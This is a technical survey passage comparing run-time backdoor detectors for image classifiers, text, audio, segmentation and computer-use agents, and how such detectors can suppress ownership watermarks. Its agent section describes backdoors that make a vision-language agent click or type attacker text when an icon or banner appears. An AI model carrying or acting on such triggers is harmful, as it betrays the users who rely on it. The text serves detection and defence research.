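| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
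| Blended | 54.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 2.6 |
| PhysicalBA | 90.6 | 24.0 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| WaNet | 76.7 | 28.1 | 69.2 | 8.2 |
| ISSBA | 93.9 | 20.7 | 17.2 | 0.6 |

IBD-PSC behaves as the theorem implies against WaNet but not against BadNets, where the predicted label changed for nearly all clean images of the target class. Hou and colleagues call this result unexpected and leave its explanation to later work.

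The SCALE-UP columns support the suspicion that a backdoored network gives many overexposed images the target label, with or without a trigger. All the attacks had the same target class, aeroplanes, and images of aeroplanes may keep their label when brightened even without a backdoor. But that alone would not explain why the rate varies from 54% to 94% between attacks.

IBD-PSC also has more false alarms on simple images. On networks without a backdoor, it flagged 2–3% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 6–7% on GTSRB (road signs) and under 0.4% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Clipping cannot be the cause, because IBD-PSC does not change the pixels. This gives some support to Guo and colleagues' view that overfitting, as well as clipping, makes road signs difficult for SCALE-UP.

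### TED++: following an image through the layers

Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, start from the idea that a triggered image takes an unusual route to its label. In the early layers, the network processes a triggered stop sign much like other stop signs, and only later does its internal representation move towards the target class. An earlier method, TED, looked for such detours by comparing an image with clean images at every layer. TED++ refines it:

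1. At each layer, sort the defender's clean images by how close their activations, the layer's outputs, are to those of the incoming image.
2. Record the rank of the nearest clean image whose true class matches the predicted label.
3. If even that image is further away than a radius computed from the spacing of clean images, replace the rank with the worst possible one.
4. Compare the sequence of ranks with the sequences of clean images, and flag the input if it does not fit their pattern.

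Suppose the defender has five clean images in each of ten classes, and the network labels an input "ship". If the four closest images at some layer show cats and dogs and the fifth shows a ship, the rank is 5. If that ship image lies outside the radius, the rank becomes 50.

TED lacked the radius, which matters because in a space with many dimensions, an unusual point can be far from all clean images and still have one of the "right" class as its nearest neighbour. The problem is worse when there are few clean images. With two per class on CIFAR-10, TED's average AUROC over nine attacks was 0.692, compared with 0.946 for TED++.

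With five clean images per class, TED++ averaged 0.967 on CIFAR-10 and 0.958 on GTSRB, while IBD-PSC averaged 0.888 and 0.837. Much of the gap came from source-specific attacks. On one such attack, TaCT from *Demon in the Variant*, IBD-PSC scored 0.834 on CIFAR-10 and 0.488 on GTSRB, while TED++ scored 1.000 and 0.917. Hou and colleagues had reported 0.986 for IBD-PSC against TaCT on CIFAR-10, so the size of this weakness is uncertain.

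IBD-PSC still scored higher than TED++ on CIFAR-10 against Blended (0.995 to 0.921) and WaNet (0.974 to 0.917), and in three of four tests on Tiny ImageNet. The TED++ tests seem to have been small. The AUROCs that Le and colleagues report for TED++ are all multiples of 0.0002, as they would be with 50 clean and 50 triggered images per test. If so, the tests could measure the false alarm rate only in steps of 2 percentage points.

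### STRIP and SCALE-UP in the retests

The four papers tested the older detectors on some of the same attacks and reported these AUROCs on CIFAR-10. The values from Pal and colleagues are for training images, and their SCALE-UP values are for plain SPC.

| Detector and paper | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware | TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, Liu and colleagues | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.395 | 0.283 | – |
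| STRIP, Pal and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.896 | – | – |
| STRIP, Hou and colleagues | 0.931 | 0.453 | 0.469 | 0.962 | 0.431 |
| STRIP, Le and colleagues | 0.641 | 0.739 | 0.456 | 0.987 | 0.460 |
| SCALE-UP, Pal and colleagues | 0.832 | 0.503 | 0.726 | – | – |
| SCALE-UP, Hou and colleagues | 0.962 | 0.644 | 0.672 | 0.967 | 0.614 |
| SCALE-UP, Le and colleagues | 0.964 | 0.688 | 0.725 | 0.966 | 0.600 |

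Retests did not reproduce SCALE-UP's strongest results. Guo and colleagues reported 0.918 for WaNet, but the retests gave 0.67 to 0.73. They reported 0.971 for source-specific backdoors, but the retests with TaCT gave about 0.6, which adds to the doubt about how closely their backdoor depended on its source class. Blended, which was not among the six attacks they tested, defeated or nearly defeated SCALE-UP in every retest.

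STRIP's results vary widely, from 0.641 to 1.000 on BadNets alone. Pal and colleagues trained without data augmentation and applied STRIP to training images, which may partly explain their high values. But Lin and colleagues also applied STRIP to training images, and it caught only 13% of WaNet's poisoned images.

### Better perturbations and more access

TeCo and SCALE-UP both need only labels, so comparing them shows what a better perturbation can achieve. In the main tests by Hou and colleagues, which covered seven attacks, TeCo averaged 0.867 on CIFAR-10 and SCALE-UP averaged 0.874 (recalculated from its seven values, because the printed average of 0.731 is wrong). On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, TeCo averaged 0.904 and SCALE-UP 0.747. TeCo was much better on WaNet and TaCT but much worse on PhysicalBA, whose trigger SCALE-UP detects well. TeCo can also need 15 times as many extra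 queries as SCALE-UP.

Hou and colleagues also built a version of IBD-PSC that counts labels instead of averaging probabilities. With BadNets, SCALE-UP flagged 29.0% of clean images outside the target class, the label version of IBD-PSC flagged 9.8%, and the full version flagged 1.9%. With ISSBA, the figures were 20.7%, 3.0% and 0.6%. Most of the improvement came with the switch from scaling pixels to scaling weights, and averaging probabilities removed much of the rest. The comparison does not include the label version's detection rates, so part of the drop could reflect a stricter criterion for flagging images.

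A defender who has the network's weights may be able to repair the network as well as screen its inputs. Hou and colleagues assume a defender who can read and copy the network but lacks the computing resources to repair it. For a defender who has those resources, IBD-PSC and TED++ are alternatives to methods that remove the backdoor, as well as to STRIP and SCALE-UP. Of the four later detectors, only TeCo is available to a customer who rents a classifier.

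It is still unclear whether newer run-time detectors fix these weaknesses for image classifiers. RPP, from 2026, needs further testing by groups other than its designers. Two other detectors from that year target different systems. *STEP* screens audio, and *IDEA* screens the inputs of agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface.

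## Detecting ownership watermarks with the same tests

The owner of a model or dataset can watermark it by planting a backdoor, keeping the trigger secret, and later checking whether a suspect model reacts to the trigger. STRIP, ShrinkPad and SCALE-UP respond to a backdoor's behaviour, whatever its purpose, so they can also detect these watermarks. Someone who has stolen a model or dataset could use the tests to stop the owner from proving the theft.

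### Marking a model

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) watermarked image classifiers using 100 abstract pictures unrelated to the classes. They gave each picture a random label, such as "automobile", and trained the network on these pictures along with its ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, the watermarked network gave all 100 pictures their assigned labels. A network without the watermark matched only 7% of them, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary images was 93.8% with the watermark and 93.4% without.

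A dishonest claimant could try to claim someone else's model by choosing some pictures and recording the labels it gives them. Adi and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic commitment, which the owner publishes before any dispute. It hides the pictures but stops the owner from changing them later. To prove ownership, the owner opens the commitment before a trusted party, such as a judge, who checks the model's answers. Anyone who then learns the pictures can retrain the model on them to remove the watermark, so the owner needs either a new set for each public proof or a more complex protocol that keeps the pictures hidden.

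### Marking a dataset

The owner of a dataset does not control the training, so they have to rely on data poisoning. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) add a line or a cross to a tenth of the images before release and change their labels to a target class. They use the BadNets and Blended methods, as an attacker would. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of networks trained on the data by less than one percentage point, and the trigger worked on at least 94% of images.

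To check a suspect model, the owner takes 100 images from classes other than the target class, queries the model on each one with and without the trigger, and uses a statistical test to check whether the trigger raises the probability of the target label by more than 0.2. The trigger raised this probability by at least 0.93 in the marked CIFAR-10 networks and hardly changed it in networks trained on unmarked data.

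### A verification with 30 queries

If the model returns only labels, the owner can count them. Suppose a suspect classifier has ten classes, and the owner sends it 30 triggered images, none of them from the target class. If a model without the watermark gave each image the target label with a probability of 1/10, the owner would expect three target labels. The probability of getting exactly j is

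C(30, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(30 − j)

where C(30, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of 30. Adding up these probabilities gives the chance of reaching any given count.

| Target labels among 30 answers | Probability without a watermark |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | 59% |
| 6 or more | 7.3% |
| 8 or more | 0.8% |
| 10 or more | 0.05% |

An owner who accepts a 1% risk of accusing an innocent model needs the suspect model to return the target label at least eight times. A marked model whose trigger works 95% of the time would return it 28 or 29 times.

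The baseline of 1/10 is an assumption, and the true baseline can be much higher. *CBW* (2025), which marks speech datasets, notes that even an unmarked model sometimes outputs the target label, so a single query proves nothing. In *X-Mark*, Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026) marked chest X-rays with patterns that resemble natural features of the images. These patterns raised the probability of the target label by 0.26 on average even in a model trained on unmarked data. If such a model gave the target label to 26% of triggered images, it would do so for eight or more out of 30 in over half of all tests. Owners should therefore measure the baseline on models they know were not trained on the marked data.

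The choice of test also affects the strength of the evidence. When only labels are available, Li, Zhu and colleagues use a Wilcoxon test, which depends on the rank order of the class numbers, even though the numbering is arbitrary. They advise owners to choose a target label near the middle of the numbering. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, their p-values (the probability of such a strong result by chance) were as high as 0.018, even though the trigger worked on at least 83% of images. Counting target labels would give far stronger evidence, because an unmarked model that guessed would give the target label to about one image in 200.

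### Why a detector cannot tell whose trigger it has found

A BadNets watermark and a BadNets attack can use the same poisoned images and produce the same predictions. A run-time detector uses only those predictions, which don't show who planted the backdoor or why. Evidence of ownership must come from another source, such as a commitment with an early date.

A company that filters its inputs for security may therefore block an owner's verification queries without knowing that its model has a watermark. If the company investigates the alarms, it cannot use the owner's published commitment to identify the trigger, because the commitment hides the trigger until the owner opens it.

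The alarm is also justified in a sense, since an owner's backdoor is a real weakness. *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (2021) warns that an adversary may use such a backdoor to manipulate deployed models' predictions. *HoneyImage* (2025) objects that verification by misclassification can harm a dataset's legitimate users. A researcher who trains on a marked dataset with the owner's permission still gets a backdoored model.

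### When verification queries pass through a filter

According to *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020), suppressing a model's reaction to the trigger may be enough to defeat an owner with only black-box access. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) considers an operator who answers suspected triggers with random labels, so the owner's chance of a match is no better than guessing.

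The effect on the example depends on how many triggers the detector misses. Suppose the trigger works on 95% of images and the detector catches 90% of them. If the operator gives flagged images a random label, each query returns the target label with probability

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.185

With the filter, the chance of getting at least eight target labels from 30 queries falls from near certainty to 18%. But each query still has an 18.5% chance of returning the target label, compared with a baseline of 10%, so the owner can make up for the filter with more queries. With 300 queries, the owner would need at least 44 target labels to keep the risk of a false accusation below 1%, and would get them about 97% of the time.

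More queries would not rescue the probability test of Li, Zhu and colleagues. They prove that it succeeds if

√(m − 1) × (W − β − τ) > t × √(W − W²)

where W is the share of triggered images that receive the target label, m the number of image pairs, β an upper limit on the target probability of clean images, τ the margin and t the cut-off from the t-distribution. With β = 0.1, τ = 0.2 and a significance level of 1%, this guarantees success if W is at least 53% for 30 pairs or 42% for 100. If the filter reduces W to 18.5%, the average rise in probability cannot reach the margin of 0.2, whatever the number of queries. The margin protects innocent models from accusation, but it also protects a guilty model behind a good enough filter.

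An operator who refuses to answer flagged queries may give the owner a different kind of evidence. If the service refuses most triggered images but answers their clean versions, the owner can test that difference. If the operator uses SCALE-UP, the difference would suggest that the model has learned the watermark, because Guo and colleagues found that triggered images did not keep their labels in a network without a backdoor. This is an inference, and it doesn't extend to filters that reject any unusual picture, since they could refuse the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues on any model.

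An operator can use ShrinkPad to suppress a watermark without refusing any queries, by shrinking and padding every input and returning the new prediction. The owner then sees ordinary, mostly correct labels. This lowers accuracy for all customers, by 3 to 24 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier.

### Four kinds of watermark

There appear to be no published results for STRIP or ShrinkPad on ownership watermarks, so the expectations below are inferences from how each detector works. For three of the four designs, researchers have tested the detectors on similar attacks.

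| Watermark | STRIP | ShrinkPad | SCALE-UP | Closest measured attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patch | probably detects | depends on training | probably detects | BadNets |
| Unrelated images with assigned labels | probably misses | unclear | unclear | none |
| A different mark in each image | probably misses | unclear | probably detects, less reliably on some networks | ISSBA, TUAP |
| Shared patch, labels left correct | probably detects | depends on training | probably detects | Label-Consistent |

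The inference from attacks to watermarks is safest for a shared patch, because the watermark and the attack are then the same. All three detectors did well against BadNets in the comparison by Guo and colleagues. But ShrinkPad may do worse against a dataset watermark, because the owner adds the patch before release, so random cropping during training would move it.

When a watermark uses unrelated images, each whole image acts as the trigger. If STRIP blends the image with a photograph, no separate pattern remains to trigger the memorised label, so the predictions will probably become uncertain. Whether ShrinkPad and SCALE-UP detect the watermark depends on how precisely the network has memorised the images, which may vary with training. The labels of flagged inputs also give an operator no clue, because each image has its own assigned label.

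*SSCL-BW* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to generate a different, nearly invisible mark for each image. This resembles ISSBA, which SCALE-UP detected but STRIP and ShrinkPad did not. The generator also learns to produce marks that push images of other classes towards the target label in a classifier without the watermark. This resembles TUAP, on which ShrinkPad and SCALE-UP both did fairly well. The two resemblances therefore lead to opposite predictions about whether ShrinkPad would detect SSCL-BW's marks.

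Leaving labels correct hides the watermark from people who inspect the training data but changes little at run time, because the owner still verifies with images from other classes and the model must mislabel them. All three detectors did well against the similar Label-Consistent attack. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) teaches the model to misclassify triggered images without a fixed target label. STRIP would probably do worse against this watermark if the model's predictions for the blended images are less confident.

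### The same result as a merit and as a failure

In the closest published test, *DATABench*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used SCALE-UP to filter verification queries. They tested it against five dataset watermarks, including the shared-trigger method of Li, Zhu and colleagues and two untargeted watermarks. SCALE-UP was one of 17 attacks meant to conceal the use of a dataset, and they concluded that none of the nine verification methods in the benchmark was robust enough. That conclusion covers all the attacks together, so it does not show how much SCALE-UP contributed.

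*DATABench* lists SCALE-UP as an attack, although Guo and colleagues had published it as a defence. Junfeng Guo and Yiming Li worked on both papers. Whether a test counts as an attack or a defence depends on whose interests the tester has in mind. STRIP's near-chance result on ISSBA is a failure for a user who fears a backdoor but would help an owner who wants to hide one.

*ArmSSL* (2026) presents low detection as a merit. It marks encoders, networks that turn images into features for other tasks, and reports that its watermark evades MM-BD and DECREE, two methods that examine a whole model for backdoors. The watermark does this by spreading marked inputs over many classes instead of sending them all to one. *Cert-LAS* (2026) treats high detection as a limitation. It examined two watermarks for image generators. One of them, SleeperMark, had a detection score above 95% when the test looked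 for out-of-place words in the prompt, but only 2.45% when it compared the generated images, so how detectable a watermark is can depend on which of these the test examines.

Wang et al. and Kulkarni et al. tested their watermarks only against fine-tuning and pruning, which change the model. The *SSCL-BW* watermark still worked on more than 92% of images after 100 rounds of fine-tuning. These tests don't show whether the watermarks would still work if an operator left the model unchanged and filtered its inputs.

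Shao and colleagues considered detection only after training. They reason that if a thief finds and removes the marked images before training, the model has arguably not used the protected data. This reasoning is lenient, because if the owner marked a tenth of the images, the thief can still train on the rest, and the owner can no longer use the watermark to prove it.

### What the owners' replies cost

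Owners can make a watermark that survives changes to the image. Kulkarni and colleagues penalise fine detail in their marks so that the marks survive resizing. The watermark kept its effect when they trained models on images reduced from 1,024 to 128 pixels across, but weakened at 64 and 32. The experiment did not test ShrinkPad, which alters images after training, but smooth patterns have resisted ShrinkPad in other experiments.

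A watermark that survives more changes should also be easier for STRIP and SCALE-UP to detect, because both flag inputs whose predictions stay stable under perturbation. The PhysicalBA attack, for example, largely evades ShrinkPad but not STRIP or SCALE-UP. An owner would want a stable watermark against ShrinkPad and a fragile one against STRIP or SCALE-UP, but doesn't know which detector the operator uses.

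Using correct labels and image-specific marks in a watermark reduces the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues report 86.8% on CIFAR-10 with their watermark and 92.5% without it, though they describe the method as not degrading performance. A BadNets watermark lowered accuracy by only one point in the same test. Correct labels can also weaken the evidence of theft at verification, as *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* found with its correct-label version.

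*Domain Watermark* modifies a dataset so that models trained on it correctly classify certain hard images that other models get wrong. Because it plants no errors, it removes the danger to legitimate users, and an operator who reviews a flagged query finds a correct answer. But the signal was weaker and more fragile in tests by Shao and colleagues. The marked model classified 67.2% of the hard images correctly, and at most 2.4% after adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. The shared-trigger watermark still worked on every image after the same training, though one method of removing noise from the training images reduced its success rate to 16.4%.

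*Data Taggants* also avoids a backdoor in the usual sense. Its secret keys are images unlike the training data, each paired with a random label. The method subtly alters the dataset so that models trained on it give the keys those labels. It aims to provide a guarantee against false accusations, which earlier methods lack according to the paper. However, a filter for unusual images might catch the keys because they look unlike normal inputs.

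A weak backdoor can also avoid detection. *Dataset ownership verification with invisible backdoors* (2025) uses triggers that seldom change the label and trains a second model to recognise their small effects on the suspect model's probabilities. STRIP would probably be poor at detecting such triggers, since its scores for clean and triggered inputs overlap when the attack success rate is low. The method verified ownership correctly in 94.6% of cases on average over four datasets, so it was wrong in about one case in 19. That error rate is high for an accusation of theft if many of the errors are false positives. The method also needs all the suspect model's probabilities, so an operator could block the test by returning only labels, without having to detect the triggered inputs.

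## Text, audio, segmentation and computer-use agents

STRIP, ShrinkPad and SCALE-UP alter an image's pixels, but the same reasoning could apply to any input that can carry a trigger. A defender needs an alteration that affects the trigger differently from the ordinary content, and a way to tell whether the network's answer has changed. Both can be hard to find outside image classification. For example, averaging two sentences doesn't produce a third sentence, and a network that writes a paragraph gives no single label to compare.

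### Replacing words

Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended STRIP to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA. For text, they replaced blending with word replacement. The defender makes many copies of the incoming text and alters each one as follows:

1. Draw a clean text at random from a held-back collection.
2. Rank its words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in that text but rare in others.
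3. Use the highest-ranked words to replace 70% of the words in the copy, at randomly chosen places.

The defender then scores the copies by their average entropy, as in STRIP.

Blending images leaves a fainter version of the whole trigger in every copy, whereas replacing words in a text either keeps or removes each trigger word. In one test, the trigger was seven words at fixed places in a 100-word film review. If the defender replaces 70 words at random, about two trigger words remain on average. All seven remain in only about one copy in 8,000, and none remain in 7.5% of copies. STRIP-ViTA detected this trigger well, so the network must have responded to a few of the trigger words without the others.

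Replacement removes a one-word trigger entirely from 70% of the copies. Gao and colleagues varied the trigger from one to 15 words and found that longer triggers were easier to detect. They attribute this to the attack success rate, which was 70% for a single word and at least 97% for longer triggers. It may also have helped that part of a long trigger is more likely to survive replacement.

Detection was harder for the film-review network because it had only two classes, positive and negative. Half the randomly drawn reviews shared the input's sentiment, so their words may have reinforced a clean prediction instead of changing it. Gao and colleagues therefore drew words only from reviews with the opposite sentiment to the predicted one. At a false alarm rate of 3%, this reduced the miss rate from 10.3% to 2.05%.

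Blending needs little adaptation for audio because sound waves can be added together. STRIP-ViTA mixes the incoming recording with a clean one. Its audio tests used spoken digits, with background noise as the trigger.

| Task and network (2019) | Miss rate at 3% false alarms | Miss rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent network | 3.5% | 19.6% |
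| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.1% |
| Spoken digits, one-dimensional convolutional network | 3.55% | 5.35% |
| Spoken digits, convolutional network on spectrograms | 5.45% | 7.75% |

The audio figures exclude recordings on which the trigger failed. The paper's headline average miss rates at 3% false alarms, 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio, are somewhat lower than the table supports. In the table, the miss rate averages 1.9% across all three text networks and 4.5% across the two audio networks. The 1.1% matches the average of only two of the text networks, and the 3.55% is the rate for one audio network.

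The larger problem is that the miss rate rises quickly when the operator wants fewer false alarms. On images, the same paper reports no misses at a false alarm rate of 1%, even when the researchers blended ordinary photographs with road signs from an unrelated dataset. On consumer complaints, the recurrent network let almost a fifth of triggered texts through at that rate. In a further test with ten triggers, one for each class, a few clean complaints had extremely low entropy. A threshold low enough to accept most of them also let through many of the complaints containing some of the triggers.

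### When changing the volume changes nothing

In 2026, *STEP* tested several detectors on a wider range of audio triggers, using seven different backdoors in a network that recognises 251 speakers by voice. STRIP, which mixed each recording with ten others, had an average AUROC of 0.904. It was nearly perfect on triggers that add a sound, such as a fixed tone, but scored 0.766 on EmoBack, which changes the emotional tone of the voice, and 0.762 on TrojanRoom, which adds the echo of a particular room. These two triggers alter the whole recording, and mixing in another voice disrupts them along with the speech.

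The obvious counterpart of brightening an image is making a recording louder. The researchers ran SCALE-UP with five volume factors from 1.2 to 2.0, and its AUROC was 0.50 for every attack, no better than chance. They trace this to the way audio networks prepare their input. Many of them normalise each recording separately, for example by subtracting its mean μ from every sample value x and dividing by its standard deviation σ. Making the recording n times as loud multiplies all three quantities by n, which then cancels:

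original: (x − μ) / σ

louder: (nx − nμ) / (nσ) = (x − μ) / σ

The network therefore receives the same numbers at every volume and gives the same label each time, so every recording, clean or triggered, has a scaled prediction consistency of 1. The AUROC is 0.5 because it counts each tie as half.

Image classifiers usually subtract a fixed mean μ and divide by a fixed standard deviation σ, both computed from the whole dataset. Multiplying an image's pixel values x by n to brighten it therefore changes the network's input, because μ and σ stay the same. An image classifier that normalised each picture separately would also cancel SCALE-UP's alteration, except for the effect of clipping.

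A second experiment supports this explanation. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.98 on a speaker-verification network whose code does not normalise each recording, compared with 0.50 for a fixed-tone trigger in the main test. The trigger in the second experiment was equivalent to a fixed tone, so the type of trigger can't explain the difference. But the network, dataset and task also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate normalisation.

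An operator who does not know how a rented network prepares its input can run clean recordings through it at different volumes. If the labels never change, SCALE-UP cannot distinguish clean recordings from those containing a trigger. Larger scaling factors would not help unless they made the recordings clip.

### Mixing voices and changing the room

*STEP* also proposes a detector that looks for two opposite signs of a trigger. One test mixes the recording with other voices and, like STRIP, treats an unchanged label as suspicious. The other adds noise or echo, filters out high frequencies or changes the speed, while keeping the speech intelligible. Like ShrinkPad for images, it treats a changed label as suspicious.

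The detector uses only predicted labels and needs 26 altered copies of each recording, made up of 15 mixtures and 11 changed conditions. For each type of alteration, it learns how often labels change on clean recordings and computes an anomaly score for how far a recording departs from that pattern. It adds the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less among clean recordings. If the mixing score had a variance of 0.01 and the other score 0.04, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2. This rule needs no triggered examples, but the score that varies less among clean recordings may not be the one that best separates them from triggered recordings.

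The researchers tested each half separately. The values are AUROCs.

| Trigger (2026) | STRIP | Mixing only | Changed conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Emotional tone of voice | 0.766 | 0.566 | 0.944 | 0.977 |
| Echo of a room | 0.762 | 0.581 | 0.940 | 0.957 |

Mixing alone works for the added tone but hardly at all for the other two triggers. Changing the conditions works for all three, though less well for the tone. Combining the two works at least as well as either alone on each trigger. This is some of the best available evidence that a stability test and a change test can compensate for each other's weaknesses.

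STRIP does better than the mixing half on the last two triggers, although both mix the input with other voices. One difference is that STRIP uses the network's probabilities, while the mixing half counts changed labels. A trigger that no longer determines the label may still affect the network's confidence.

The combined detector's AUROC averaged 0.979 over all seven attacks. If its threshold is set so that the false alarm rate equals the miss rate, both are 4.5%, compared with 13.5% for STRIP. A voice assistant at this setting would still flag about one clean command in 22. The average AUROC barely changed with another network on the same speaker task, at 0.983. When the task was changed to recognising spoken commands, also with different networks, the average fell to 0.926 for a convolutional network and 0.915 for a recurrent one.

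The researchers argue that an attacker would struggle to evade both halves at once, because a trigger prominent enough in the recording to survive noise and echo tends to survive mixing too. They did not test such an attack, though the results for PhysicalBA on images fit the argument.

### A label for every pixel

A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. A backdoor may change the labels in only a small region, for example by labelling one car's pixels as road. A detector that checks the image only as a whole can then miss the attack because the rest of the output is normal.

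STRIP's entropy can be computed for each pixel. The defender blends the image with N others, computes the entropy H of each pixel's class probabilities in each blend, and averages over all blends and all P pixels:

score = (sum of H over all blends and pixels) / (N × P)

Suppose the average entropy is 1.0 throughout a clean image, and a trigger reduces it to 0 on a car that covers 4% of the pixels. The image's score falls only to

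0.96 × 1.0 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.96

For comparison, STRIP's scores for clean images had a standard deviation of about 0.30 on one of the original CIFAR-10 networks. If segmentation scores varied by a similar amount from scene to scene, a drop of 0.04 would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

Looking for small regions of low entropy would avoid this dilution but could raise more false alarms, because blending disrupts content only where the two images differ. Street scenes usually have sky at the top and road at the bottom, so a blend of two scenes often combines sky with sky and road with road. The network can remain confident about those regions even if the image is clean.

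ShrinkPad and SCALE-UP would also need a new comparison. After shrinking and padding, the defender would have to move the predicted label map back into place before counting the pixels whose labels changed. If the trigger is on the car itself, it keeps its place on the car after shrinking and may keep working. For SCALE-UP, a count of unchanged pixels over the whole image would be diluted in the same way as the entropy score.

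In 2026, *Poisoning the Pixels* tested six existing defences against backdoors designed for segmentation, and none protected the networks reliably. Some of these backdoors affect only chosen objects in a scene, and others work only under a further condition, such as a car being red. Backdoors that need such a condition pose much the same problem for STRIP as source-specific backdoors do.

### Screenshots and clicks

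A computer-use agent receives an instruction and a screenshot and returns an action, such as clicking a point or typing text. *IDEA* (2026) tested STRIP and SCALE-UP on such agents. The agents were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a network that processes images and language, with five different backdoors.

To adapt STRIP, the researchers blended each screenshot half and half with ten clean ones. An agent's output has no fixed list of classes, so they computed entropy over the probabilities of the first word fragments that name the nine types of action. They used 1,000 clean steps, each made up of a screenshot, an instruction and the resulting action, to set the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate.

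STRIP caught 93.7% of steps in which an icon in a fixed corner made the agent click a fixed point. It caught 16.9% when the icon appeared at a random place and the agent clicked the icon itself. It caught 5.8% of steps with a faint overlay across the whole screen, 3.1% with a pop-up banner, and none when the icon made the agent type the attacker's text.

The choice of output probably explains part of this failure. The entropy measures the agent's uncertainty about the type of action, not about where it will click. STRIP also blends only the screenshot, which leaves any instruction to click unchanged. A clean step can therefore have low entropy even if the agent can no longer locate the button, and most of these backdoors also cause clicks.

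STRIP's AUROC on the randomly placed icon was still 0.868, despite the low detection rate at the 1% target.

For SCALE-UP, the researchers multiplied the screenshot's pixel values by 2, 3, 4 and 5. They counted two actions as the same if they were of the same type and either typed the same text or clicked within 50 pixels of each other or inside the same target. The score was the average agreement between the agent's action on the original screenshot and its actions on the four scaled ones.

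SCALE-UP never raised an alarm, on clean or triggered steps, for any of the five backdoors. The threshold rule explains why. To keep false alarms to 1%, the rule takes the 1,000 clean scores in rising order and uses the one at position

1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, rounded up to 991

The threshold is the tenth-highest clean score, and a step is flagged only if it scores above that. If at least ten clean steps keep the same action in all four copies, the threshold is 1, the highest possible score, so no step can be flagged. Flagging ties as well would have flagged every clean step with a score of 1.

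Perfect scores on clean steps are to be expected, because many screens are mostly dark text on a white background, which brightening barely changes, as with a handwritten digit. The instruction also stays the same each time. The result therefore shows that SCALE-UP had no usable setting at 1% false alarms, but not whether triggered steps were more stable than clean ones on average.

The paper's second test of SCALE-UP broke ties with tiny random numbers and caught at most 0.9% of triggered steps. The result is inconclusive because the score, as the paper describes it, counts actions that change, while SCALE-UP looks for predictions that stay the same.

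The researchers also tried two language-based tests. In the first, they reworded the instruction in four ways and compared the resulting actions, but the scores tied and the test never raised an alarm either. In the second, they asked the agent whether the screenshot or its proposed action looked suspicious. The agent recognised 48.1% of the pop-up attacks but at most 2.8% of the others.

### Stability without a label

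An agent's actions can be compared by type and position. Transcripts and chatbot answers are harder to compare, because a harmless alteration of the input can change a few words of the output. For example, a speech recogniser might return "turn on the kitchen light" for the original recording and "turn on the kitchen lights" after the defender adds some noise. A detector that requires an exact match would treat this difference the same way as a transcript about something else. It would therefore count nearly every long transcript as unstable, whether or not the input contained a trigger.

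*STEP* suggests measuring how similar the sequences are, for instance by the character error rate. This is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the first. Here one added letter in a text of 25 characters gives an error rate of 1/25, or 4%. The detector could then count a sequence as changed only if the difference is large. The paper did not test this version.

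Counting the characters that differ between outputs is less suitable for a language model that answers questions. "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris" mean the same but differ in many characters, while adding "not" changes only a few characters but can reverse an answer's meaning. Many chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. The defender would need to compare meanings, or one property such as whether the model refused the request, and first measure how much answers to the unaltered prompt vary.

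A small attack can also go unnoticed in a long answer. If a backdoor adds one harmful line to a page of otherwise normal code, the page may be almost identical with or without that line. This is the same dilution problem as in segmentation, but with words instead of pixels.

*STEP* mentions two defences for language models that use other signs: ONION, which filters suspicious words out of the input, and BEAT, which probes a language model that the defender can only query. A defender with access to the network can also compare its internal state before and after the input is altered, so that the wording of the output no longer matters.

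### Changing the instruction

*IDEA* proposes a detector that takes this last approach. It reads the agent's decision state, a list of 2,048 numbers inside the network from which the agent produces the first part of its action. On a clean step, the instruction should determine the action, so changing the instruction should change this state a lot. A trigger weakens the instruction's control over the action, or gives too much control to a part of the screen that the instruction does not mention.

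The detector first checks whether the decision state is unusually far from those of clean steps. About 95% of clean steps pass as normal here and need no further tests. For the remainder, it does the following:

1. Replace the instruction with up to four others, each telling the agent to click a different visible element, and measure how far the decision state moves.
2. Blur up to four regions of the screenshot in turn, and record the largest movement.
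3. Compare both movements with those of clean steps whose states are equally unusual. Let v be how far the first falls below the normal value and u how far the second rises above it, each in units of the normal spread.
4. Flag the step if √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²) exceeds a threshold.

Like the audio detector, this detector combines two signs, because the first test flags stability and the second flags change. Negative values count as 0, so a normal result on one test can't hide an abnormal result on the other. In one example with a randomly placed icon, u was 1.35 and v was 3.63, so the score was √(1.35² + 3.63²) = 3.87, well above the threshold of 1.15. In an example with the full-screen overlay, u was 5.00 and v was −1.73, because the new instructions had moved the state more than usual. The negative v counted as 0, so the score was 5.00, all of it from the blurring test.

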